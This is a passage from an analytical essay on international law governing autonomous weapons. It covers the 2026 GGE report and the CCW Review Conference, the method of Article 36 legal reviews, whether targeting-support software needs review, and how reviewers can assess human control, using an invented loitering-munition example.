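The adopted text probably still includes legal reviews, because just before adoption Türkiye referred to the reviews in paragraph 37 and said that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. But the experts did not agree on reviewing a system again after it is modified. Ireland regretted that these repeat reviews were left out, and France wanted experts to do more work on them and on the technical side of testing. The United States said the group had not had enough time to settle when and how states should review modifications. A drone's recognition model may get new parameters every few weeks, and the states have not agreed whether an approval given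 in January still covers the version flying in June.

The text is firmer on responsibility. According to the ICRC's statement in the United Nations transcript, the report affirms that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about using autonomous weapons to a machine. An army that has bombed an excavator cannot blame the software for choosing it. However, France said that how to implement accountability in practice was one of the subjects still to be worked out, and Mexico would have liked stronger provisions on accountability.

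### What each state thinks it accepted

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the delegations that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Norway said, more mildly, that several measures had not matured in time. On Thursday, Brazil had called further dilution of the draft untenable, and Switzerland had warned that it could endanger the whole package. Both joined the consensus on a weaker text a day later because they wanted a foundation for negotiations, and a single refusal would have left them without an agreed report.

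Türkiye set out the terms of its consent in the most detail. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, it said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it understood the word "must" in the report to apply to each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. It ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, which an outside reviewer would want to see. It also denied that the group's work could serve as a step towards a treaty. Other states do not have to accept these terms.

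Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important part of complying with IHL and that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons offer large advantages in reducing harm. On this view, a state that is satisfied with its own arrangements for a six-hour search would need to show others little more.

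The United States called the paragraphs on control and human judgment a critical advance because they explain why both are necessary for compliance and how they relate. The delegation made a small concession by accepting the word "control", which American policy avoids. It asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice.

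In a brief statement, China welcomed the report and asked for a next mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not mention human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's earlier positions commit to human control rhetorically but leave ample room for interpretation.

A majority of the CCW's parties now want negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favor, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Norway argued that negotiators could settle the gaps in the elements during the negotiations, and Austria said that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. The ICRC stressed that the group's mandate was over.

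Singapore replied that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed outside it. This is a serious objection because Russia and the United States are among the reluctant states. India also preferred further deliberation, and suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Waiting also has a drawback, because armed forces are already adopting the technology while talks continue.

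### How much of control the text defines

The report establishes that control and human judgment are necessary and what they are for, but not how much of either is enough. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply them in practice, and Norway said that the limits of acceptable autonomy still had to be determined. A post in the Lieber Institute's journal concludes that the report "does little more than reiterate existing" humanitarian law, though it finds some value in the time the talks have gained.

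Two governments could therefore accept the elements as delegations describe them and still disagree about the farmland drone. One could argue that the officer controlled it indirectly and that her army understood its effects from tests, while the other could argue that nobody can judge six hours of strikes in advance.

The elements give the people who review the drone for their own government a sensible question to ask, whether the weapon's effects can be understood in the circumstances where the army means to use it. The elements don't define what answer would be good enough, so in practice the reviewers will have to decide.

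### The Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), said 163 states had used it to call for negotiating an instrument. These votes did not decide what would happen in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states cannot act by majority as they can in the General Assembly.

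The CCW's Review Conference opened there on 16 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had urged it to give negotiators one year to write a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

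The parties reached agreement early on Saturday, 21 November. The GGE has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. The experts would therefore revisit the prohibitions they had cut back in September.

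Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A News reported that she insisted a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because it is for an instrument, not just elements of one. But the states that removed wording in September will take part again, and the agreement creates no new restrictions in the meantime. An army that wants to field the farmland drone before 2028 still has to comply with existing law, and in most cases its own government will be the one checking compliance.

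## How a weapons review is carried out

Governments can design their own procedures for reviewing weapons, but the closest thing to a common method comes from the ICRC. Lawand (2006) based it on the treaty text and the published rules of six states in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*. Experts from ten governments commented on her drafts. Sanders and Copeland (2020) call it the broadly accepted traditional method in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Suppose an army follows this method when deciding whether to buy the farmland drone from a foreign manufacturer.

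### What sets off a review

According to Lawand, a state that makes its own weapons should review a new one at the design stage, again while engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. This applies even if the state only means to export the weapon. Early reviews save money because a weapon can take years to develop, and a late review may find that it is illegal. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks the first review can be less intensive than later ones, which makes sense when the weapon is still only an idea.

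An army that buys a weapon has to carry out its own review before signing the contract. It may not rely on the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in the sale, or on a review by the exporting state, which may have joined fewer treaties or may plan to use the weapon differently. For example, the exporting state may plan to fly a drone over desert, while the buyer plans to fly it over farmland. Britain reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. A weapon counts as new when the army first buys it, even if it has been on the market for ten years.

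Other events can trigger a review. Modifying a weapon may require a new review, though lawyers disagree about how big the change has to be. A state that joins a new treaty may have to re-examine weapons it already owns. Buchan writes that a state must review software developed for the police as soon as it identifies a military use for it.

### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" but does not define these terms. Buchan reports wide agreement that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Many states also include the parts a weapon needs to work. The Netherlands and Switzerland gave the example of a targeting sensor in a missile system.

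Buchan applies this to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system that detects incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and fires interceptors at them. He regards the whole system as one weapon because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a target to engaging it. The drone's recognition software is part of the weapon for the same reason, so reviewers must examine it as well as the warhead.

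A means of warfare is usually defined as non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way forces use their weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. Releasing two hundred of the drones as a swarm would itself be a method, so the army would have to review it even if the single drone had already passed.

Some states review less than this. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Boulanin (2015) notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that Germany declared, when it joined Additional Protocol I, that it would apply the protocol's new rules only to conventional weapons.

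### Who reviews, and on what evidence

Sweden assigns weapons reviews to a committee, which it calls a delegation. The government appoints the members under a 1994 ordinance, while most other states with published procedures leave reviews to the defence ministry. When Lawand described it, the committee included weapons researchers, members of the Surgeon-General's office and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. It could open a review on its own initiative, and the ordinance allowed appeals to the government.

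Australia's 2005 instruction put the head of the defence force's legal service in charge of weapons reviews. Other defence agencies had to give this official ballistics data, technical guidance and experts, and the official kept a register of all reviews. The Australian Department of Defence also requires its staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point when they study, develop or buy a weapon. No new or materially modified weapon may enter service without a legal review.

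Britain had not released its internal instructions to the ICRC by 2006. Its 2004 military manual describes reviews carried out in stages as a weapon moves from idea to purchase. British reviewers also try to anticipate changes in the law, so that the Ministry of Defence doesn't pay for something that a treaty may soon forbid. In a 2016 document quoted by Buchan, the ministry promised a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

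A committee is more likely to have a doctor or an engineer present when a question comes up, whereas a single official has to know whom to ask. Another advantage of the Swedish arrangement is that the department that wants the weapon does not appoint the people who judge it. Lawand doesn't prescribe either model, but she insists that the reviewers be impartial and know IHL thoroughly.

She also lists what they should receive:

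- A full technical description, including the intended targets and the way the weapon does damage.
- Figures on accuracy and failure rates, the area the weapon covers, and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space.
- Medical evidence on the expected wounds, the likely death rate and any lasting disability.
- Scientific studies of damage to the environment and how long it would last.

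Reviewers should be able to order tests if information is missing. United States Army rules let the Judge Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, demand experiments such as studies of the wounds a projectile causes.

The reviewers will mainly want to know how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for tanks, and on what terrain and in what weather. The manufacturer may have most of these figures. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that contracts and trade secrets can keep companies from sharing such data with governments. An army would therefore do well to demand the data during purchase negotiations, while it can still refuse to buy.

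### The legal tests in order

The reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule bans this kind of weapon. Existing bans cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, lasers designed to blind people, and weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so an anti-personnel mine would fail review in a country that belongs to the 1997 convention banning such mines but might pass elsewhere. No treaty forbids the farmland drone as such, so at this stage the reviewers would mostly check its warhead.

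If the reviewers find no specific ban, they turn to the general rules. One of these forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and it protects soldiers as well as civilians. The reviewers weigh the expected injuries against the military advantage. States disagree on how to do this, though they generally accept that suffering with no military purpose breaks the rule. A drone with an ordinary explosive warhead should pass, since military doctors have long experience with blast and fragment wounds. A weapon that injured people in an unfamiliar way would need much more medical evidence.

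Another rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. A rifle passes this test easily because a soldier can aim it, but it is the hardest test for the drone because the software does the aiming. Boulanin writes that the lawful use of an automated weapon depends primarily on the system's own ability to comply with the targeting rules. He therefore wants reviewers to also consider distinction, proportionality and precautions, which are otherwise mostly the commander's concern.

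Additional Protocol I also protects the environment. It forbids a weapon if its users want it to do "widespread, long-term and severe" damage there, or if they should foresee that it will. The threshold is high because the damage must meet all three conditions, and the drone's small warhead would fall far below it. The ICRC's study of customary law found that the United States appears to be a persistent objector to the rule, meaning a state that is exempt from a customary rule because it has consistently opposed it.

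Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law" that binds the state, so reviewers may have to look beyond IHL. Sweden, Switzerland and Britain see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers sometimes do police work, for example on peacekeeping missions. How far human rights law applies during war is disputed.

The last test, the Martens clause, is the most controversial. It dates from 1899 and applies where no treaty covers a situation, keeping people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawand thinks that reviewers should consult it when they find no relevant rule, and that a weapon which in itself offends against these principles would be contrary to the clause. She cites the International Court of Justice, which in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid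 changes in military technology. Human Rights Watch, which Boulanin quotes, wants reviewers to recognise that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable under the clause.

Buchan thinks the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules and is not a separate test. He finds that states have mostly treated it that way. In 2015 the US delegation in Geneva said that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon".

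This test matters a good deal for autonomous weapons because most of the others concern a weapon's effects. Someone who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill, however accurately it chooses, has little else to rely on. But nobody has set out how a reviewer should establish what public conscience demands, and a few lawyers in a defence ministry are poorly placed to find out. Probably few of them would refuse a weapon on this ground alone.

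### Normal or expected use

Reviewers apply these tests to the weapon's "normal or expected use", a phrase from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. A soldier can shoot prisoners with any rifle, so hardly any weapon would pass if possible misuse counted against it. For this reason, under the commentary, states do not have to foresee or analyse every misuse.

The expected use may differ from what the manufacturer recommends. Lawand wants reviewers to look at the army's doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. If the manufacturer recommends the drone for open country but the army plans to launch it over villages, the reviewers have to examine its use over villages. The drone will sometimes dive on an excavator by mistake even if the officer follows every instruction, so this error is not misuse.

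Expected use can also change after approval. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) mentions Project Maven, an American system that started as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting, which an approval for video analysis would not cover.

### What the reviewers can decide

The reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for changes or refuse it. Lawand recommends putting any conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, so that they reach the people who use the weapon. Australia's 2024 guide provides template wording for reviewers: use of the weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

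Buchan describes an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist based on these results. Reviewers could similarly approve the drone only for short flights over a small area without villages.

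Conditions can also include human control. If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan writes, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If no condition is enough, the army is not allowed to deploy it. A review could make human control compulsory for a particular weapon without a new treaty. The conditions only work if the officer who launches the drone knows them. At an expert meeting in 2023, several participants said that users and their legal advisers need to understand the circumstances for which the reviewers approved a system.

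The reviewers may also send the weapon back for changes. If a weapon does not comply with IHL, Sweden's ordinance directs the committee to press for design changes, a different project or limits on use. For the drone, the committee might ask for a more reliable radio link so that the officer could call off an attack.

Lawand finds it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable decision from the reviewers. If they find that IHL prohibits the weapon, she argues, the law requires the state to stop the project. Some national rules are less strict. United States Navy rules forbid buying or fielding a weapon without a legal review, but the passage Lawand quotes does not require the review to be favourable.

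Goussac and Liivoja, in their Lieber Institute post, describe the result of a weapons review as legal advice, which the decision-maker receives along with technical, strategic and ethical advice. They hold that a finding of illegality should override the other advice, while a minister may still reject a lawful weapon for other reasons.

### Whether states outside the Protocol have the same duty

Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, and the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not among them. They have the same duty only if it also exists in customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

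Lawand writes that the duty arguably covers every state. States may not use illegal weapons, so a state that takes this seriously must find out whether its new weapons are legal. The ICRC has also derived the duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect and ensure respect for IHL. Assaad and Dorsey also hold that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law.

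Buchan is more doubtful. Although international courts sometimes treat membership as wide as the Protocol's as evidence of customary law, most parties seem not to hold reviews. Those that do may simply be obeying the treaty, so their reviews are little evidence of what they would consider binding without it. The conduct of states outside the Protocol is better evidence, but Buchan could find only two of them that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel.

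The United States and Israel give little support to the argument that customary law requires weapons reviews. The United States set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol, but it treats them as policy and told the GGE that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not describe them as a duty.

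Buchan also counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier treaty with a review obligation, which would strengthen the argument that the obligation is customary law. This looks mistaken, because in the text, which Lawand reprints, the parties only reserve the right to reach an understanding about future inventions. The declaration does not oblige a state to examine its own weapons.

Buchan himself argues for a narrower duty. Every state must respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and in his view a state cannot do so without checking a weapon before fielding it. This customary duty does not require a review during study or development, and the state only has to check the weapon against IHL. If the American army developed the farmland drone, it would have to check the drone's legality before use but not while engineers were still designing it. This position is the most convincing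 because it doesn't depend on a general practice of reviews, which may not exist. It makes little difference in the United States for now because policy already requires a review, but the government could change that policy.

### Whether a decision-support system needs a review

If the army uses the drone's recognition software only to propose targets on an officer's screen, it is less clear whether Article 36 covers the software, because the software doesn't fire anything.

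The case for a review depends mainly on the word "means" in "means of warfare". Boulanin wrote in 2015 that a surveillance system requires a review if it collects and processes information for targeting. Buchan applies this to three systems that Israel used in Gaza, which he describes from press and Human Rights Watch reports. Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Although analysts check the proposals and senior officers decide, Buchan classes all three as means of warfare because they help people find targets and so directly affect Israel's ability to attack.

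One can object to reviewing targeting software as a weapon because the officer, not the software, makes the attack. Armies have long used maps, photographs and informers' reports to find targets, and it would be odd to review a map as a weapon. A 1979 United States Army regulation limited weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage, which software on a screen does not do.

It is also hard to decide which software needs a review. Buchan exempts software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. But an officer who uses a terrain map to check how close a tank is to a village is also using it for targeting. If all such software needed a review, the reviewers would have to examine a large part of an army's software.

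The usual tests don't suit decision-support systems very well, because a list of targets doesn't itself injure anyone or damage the environment. Assaad and Dorsey want armies to review these systems, but think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass. They see the problem more in how forces use such systems than in their design, since the systems propose targets so fast and in such numbers that it becomes harder to comply with international humanitarian law.

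A review is still useful, because Lawand's guide requires reviewers to examine a means of warfare together with its expected method of use. If the army plans to have one officer go through eighty proposals an hour, that pace is part of the expected use. The reviewers can ask whether anyone could verify targets that quickly. If not, they could approve the software on condition that the army slows the pace or assigns more officers.

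A lighter alternative is a check under the ministry's own policy. Goussac and Liivoja mention in the Lieber Institute post that some states have created new policy frameworks for military AI. A ministry could check decision-support software under such a framework without settling whether Article 36 applies. This might be quicker, and it could cover ethical questions that Article 36 leaves aside. But a minister can lawfully waive a policy check, unlike a review that the law requires.

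Goussac and Liivoja warn against spending too much effort on whether software counts as a "weapon, means or method". They prefer the approach in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* by Damian Copeland, who also co-wrote the 2020 article on reviewing autonomous weapons. Reviewers ask which of a system's functions international law regulates, and whether the army can obey the law when it uses them. Copeland proposes that lawyers advise the designers on the law at the start, determine whether the system is legal before it is used, and monitor it afterwards.

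Under this approach, the army fairly clearly needs a legal review of how well the officer using the screen can still verify targets, because the law requires attackers to verify them and the software now does part of that work. A policy check seems enough for software further removed from an attack, such as a program that schedules engine repairs.

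## How a reviewer can test for human control

Article 36 does not mention human control, and none of the tests in Lawand's guide measures it. A reviewer who wants to refuse a weapon because nobody controls it has to derive a requirement for human control from other rules. The derivation is fairly short, but states dispute parts of it.

### From Article 36 to human control

The argument runs as follows:

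1. A state must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.
2. Using a weapon is unlawful if the people who use it cannot comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
3. With an ordinary weapon, a commander applies these rules when she orders an attack, so reviewers can leave them to her.
4. With an autonomous weapon, designers do part of this work in advance, when they choose what counts as a target and how closely an object must match. The weapon applies their choices after launch, when the commander may no longer be able to change anything.
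5. Reviewers therefore have to ask whether a commander using this weapon could still obey the rules.
6. She can do so only if she can foresee roughly what the weapon will do and confine it to attacks that she can judge lawful.

In most accounts, a large part of controlling a weapon is foreseeing and limiting what it does. If the argument is sound, lawful use requires some control.

The United States is among those who dispute step 5. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), describes the reasoning. Soldiers can use most weapons lawfully or misuse them, and the user is responsible for obeying the rules on targeting, so reviewers may assume that the user will obey them. The Netherlands takes the opposite approach, under which reviewers should refuse a weapon, or at least limit its use, unless they are satisfied that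 the armed forces can use it in compliance with these rules.

The American assumption that users will obey the law does no harm with a rifle, since nothing about a rifle prevents a soldier from holding fire. But an officer who sends the farmland drone out for six hours may be unable to respect proportionality, even if they want to. The assumption only makes sense if users are able to obey the law, and with an autonomous weapon this depends heavily on the design. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also question the strict separation between reviewer and user for such weapons.

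The American approach is still compatible with requiring a minimum of human control, because reviewers in every state must reject weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, including a drone whose effects nobody can limit.

Step 6 is based on the assumption that a person applies the rules. A reviewer who thinks a machine can apply them will test how well the drone distinguishes tanks from tractors, while one who thinks only people can will examine what the drone lets the officer know and do. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the reviewer's view on this may determine the outcome of the review.

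### Three views of where the requirement comes from

Some argue that IHL already requires human control. They infer from the rule on precautions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, that people must make the judgments the law calls for. For this reason, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) said in a provisional text that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable. It added that users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary.

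A reviewer who holds this view can refuse a drone that makes legal judgments after launch, even if it makes fewer mistakes than any officer. She might also refuse a drone that nobody can call off. The Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Some states and experts conclude from this that a person must supervise the weapon.

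Other states reply that this would make fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, since nobody can recall them after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting moves at machine speed. The comparison with missiles is limited, because little new can become apparent during a two-minute flight, while a great deal can change during a six-hour search. If nobody is watching, nothing will become apparent, so an army could escape the duty by not looking. It seems reasonable to require more supervision the longer a weapon searches.

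The main weakness of this view is that the treaties don't specify when a person must make the judgment, or how much of it that person may leave to a machine. In 2019 the GGE agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that this principle concerns who is responsible for a decision and leaves open how far people may rely on machines in making it.

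**IHL requires lawful results, and control is one way to get them.** Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite the United States, Israel and Russia as taking this approach. Under it, an army may combine people and machines as it likes, as long as the expected and actual effects are lawful. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons reduce accidental attacks on civilians by removing mistakes caused by an operator's mental state or moral attitudes.

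On this view, a reviewer can refuse a weapon that would hit too many of the wrong targets and can require human confirmation where it reduces errors, but she cannot refuse an accurate weapon simply because nobody controls it. She might even object to human control where it makes the results worse, for example by slowing a ship's automated gun.

A reviewer needs to know how accurate a weapon must be to pass. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time can pass a review, and the practitioners they consulted said it depends on the case. Some people in the Geneva debate want human performance to be the benchmark, while others would tolerate fewer failures from a machine than from a person.

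A reviewer also cannot tell from casualty counts alone whether attacks were lawful, because the proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects beforehand. An officer who bombs a crowded market to destroy one lorry breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. So even someone who cares only about results must either have a person foresee a weapon's effects or claim that software can.

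A compromise view holds that only people are responsible for applying the law, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when that makes unlawful harm less likely. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac cite Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom, among others, for this view.

**Control is an ethical demand that reviewers cannot apply until states make it law.** The group Article 36 comes close to this view. In 2013 it wanted British reviewers to treat human involvement as a condition for approving a weapon. In 2016 it argued in a briefing paper for diplomats that national reviews could not deal with autonomous weapons on their own, because international law had no clear rule on the type or level of human control and reviewers in different countries had no shared basis for judging it. Two states could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and a lenient approval might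 become a precedent for later ones.

The group also objected that only states interested in having such weapons would review them, and that these states would leave decisions about the future of warfare to small teams made up mostly of lawyers. It saw no evidence that a national review had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service.

If human control is only an ethical demand, a reviewer can reject the drone for breaking an existing rule, but not merely for lacking human control. Rejecting it on that ground would require a ministerial decision or a treaty.

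The GGE's report of September 2026 weakens this view somewhat, because a reviewer can now cite it to argue that some control is necessary, though not to argue for a particular amount. The group's complaint about inconsistent reviews therefore still holds.

One can want new law and still use legal reviews in the meantime. A post in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* argues that the ICRC, which supports reviews but also campaigns for new prohibitions, has let its advocacy overshadow its role as guardian of existing law. This criticism seems a little unfair, since a clear prohibition would give reviewers a definite rule to apply.

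The three views differ most over a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a manufacturer offered a drone that recognised tanks and nearby civilians better than any officer, and an army wanted to leave it over a whole province for a week. A reviewer who believes that IHL requires human judgment would refuse it, while one who looks only at results would approve it. A reviewer who thinks human control must become law before a reviewer can require it would also approve the drone, but might add a note urging the minister to reject it. The choice between these views matters less for the drones armies can buy today, because on any of them a reviewer should refuse a weapon if nobody can foresee or limit its effects.

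### Turning control into questions

According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, existing law presupposes that users can foresee a weapon's effects, administer its operation within the rules, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. These abilities overlap a good deal with the components that most accounts of control share: understanding, limits on use, intervention and responsibility.

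Dustin Lewis, a legal researcher at Harvard, made a more detailed list for the ICRC's law and policy blog, following a workshop in December 2018. It has sixteen things that reviewers might assess in weapons involving AI. He does not claim that the law requires reviewers to consider each one, or that the list is complete.

Four of the tests concern people. Reviewers would check that humans keep their legal agency, have the intent and knowledge on which legal responsibility depends, and make the value judgments themselves, and that a use of the weapon can be attributed to a state and an individual. Four concern the software: how it represents the world, its biases, how its parts depend on each other, and whether people can explain its use. Another five matter mainly once a weapon is in service: monitoring, thresholds for switching it off or reviewing it again, what happens when a safety feature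 degrades, limits on improvisation, and maintenance that anticipates faults.

A reviewer has to decide whether the software may use "proxies", such as the shape of a turret in place of "military objective". "Normative inversion" occurs when software reverses a legal presumption. For example, the law presumes that people are civilians, but a program might treat everyone as a target unless something rules them out. "Reconstructability" means that investigators can establish what went into the system, what it did and who had adopted its components, well enough for a court to examine the case.

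Lewis's list doesn't cover what evidence would satisfy a reviewer. Experts have worked on the review method in a series of meetings. At the first, which the Australian Defence Force held in Sydney in March 2023, participants set aside the argument about new rules and discussed how to carry out reviews. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, reports that the meeting produced thirty elements of possible good practice. Participants also identified several problems with existing methods. For instance, reviewers may need more information about where and how an army will use an autonomous weapon than they normally collect.

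Experts from eight states, including the United States and Britain, met in Sydney again in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists the themes they discussed, including the need for several disciplines in a review, the role of industry and the security of the systems. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts presented their own practice.

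For a weapon like the farmland drone, the four components of control lead to questions such as these:

| Component | Question | Evidence | Possible condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the officer predict what the weapon will attack in the place where she means to use it? | Test results for each kind of terrain, weather and vehicle, including objects that resemble the target | Launch only in conditions that the tests covered |
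| Understanding | Does she know how it fails? | Exercises in which officers predict what the weapon will do and then see what it does | Only officers who have passed this training may launch it |
| Limits on use | Can she judge before launch that every strike it could make would be lawful? | Surveys of people and traffic in the area; trials of the boundary and the timer | A maximum area and duration, and a list of permitted targets |
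| Limits on use | What happens when the software is unsure? | Trials with vehicles that do not appear in the training data | No attack below a fixed score, which officers cannot lower |
| Intervention | Can someone stop an attack in time? | Trials of the radio link under jamming | Launch only with a working link, or under limits that make recall unnecessary |
| Intervention | What does the weapon do when a part fails? | Trials with the link, camera or navigation switched off | The weapon disarms itself and comes down in a safe place |
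| Responsibility | Who answers for the launch, and does that person know it? | Draft orders and procedures; interviews with the staff | A named officer authorises each launch |
| Responsibility | Can investigators reconstruct a strike? | A practice investigation that uses only the weapon's own records | No launch unless a ground station is receiving the records |

The last condition is there because a munition that dives on its target destroys any recorder it carries. If the enemy jams the radio link, the army may lose both the evidence and the ability to call off the attack. An army that wants to use the weapon under jamming therefore needs another way to find out what happened, such as a second aircraft that films the strike.

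Reviewers can accept a weak answer to some of these questions if the answers to others are strong enough. If nobody can recall the weapon, for example, restricting it to a smaller area and a shorter search may make up for that. Practitioners told Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac that conditional, or "yellow-lighted", approvals have become more common.

A condition is only useful if the officer can check that she meets it. She can check "Use only if an aircraft has searched the area within the last ten minutes", but "Use only where there are no civilians" leaves her to work out how to establish that. She may still need help applying a condition. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac think that those who advise on autonomous weapons need technical training, because they may have no time to consult an engineer.

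### A loitering munition in the desert and in a town

The Harpy is a type of weapon called a loitering munition. In *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland notes that a United Nations panel referred in 2021 to the use of another loitering munition, the Turkish-made Kargu, in Libya. He cites this as a sign that autonomous weapons are no longer science fiction.

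In this invented example, an army wants to buy a loitering munition that uses a camera and a frozen model to recognise armoured vehicles. The munition can search for up to forty minutes. An officer sets the search area, the duration and the types of target. She can call off an attack by radio until a few seconds before impact, unless the enemy jams the link. The army asks its reviewers to approve the munition for use in open desert and in an enemy-held town.

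The reviewers begin with the target type, because "armoured vehicle" is too broad for either place. Many armies carry their wounded in armoured vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. These vehicles have special legal protection, but apart from the emblem they may look like troop carriers. The reviewers limit the munition to tanks, which rarely serve as ambulances. This limit excludes many lawful targets, so the army will probably object.

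In trials, the software recognises tanks well on desert sand in daylight but sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for one. The only bulldozers nearby work at an oil site, so the reviewers require officers to draw the boundary well away from it. Few people live in the rest of the area. If an officer knows that no civilians are inside the boundary, she can judge once, before launch, that attacking any tank there would be proportionate.

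Her knowledge goes out of date as people move. Suppose an aircraft checks the area just before the search begins, and that civilian vehicles travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour, or one kilometre a minute. During a search of *t* minutes, a vehicle that starts up to *t* kilometres outside the boundary could drive into the area. If the area is a square with sides of five kilometres, the aircraft has to check the square and a strip *t* kilometres wide all round it, which comes to:

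25 + 20*t* + π*t*² square kilometres

This area is about 540 square kilometres for a ten-minute search and about 5,900 for a forty-minute search. The army's aircraft can check the smaller area quickly enough, so the reviewers set the limits at 25 square kilometres and ten minutes. A faster aircraft or better radar might justify a longer search. The calculation does not account for people the aircraft fails to see, such as herders asleep in a tent, so the reviewers also want to know how well it detects people.

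They then assume that the enemy jams the radio link. With no civilians within reach, a strike would very probably be lawful even if the officer couldn't call it off, so the reviewers don't make their approval depend on the link. Jamming of the satellite navigation worries them more, because the munition might drift across the boundary and their approval depends on its staying inside. They require it to disarm itself if it can no longer determine its position to within 200 metres, and they tell officers to leave a 200-metre margin inside the edge of the area the aircraft has checked.

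The reviewers approve the munition for use in the desert on these conditions. They also require officers to stop launching it if enemy crews there begin to surrender.

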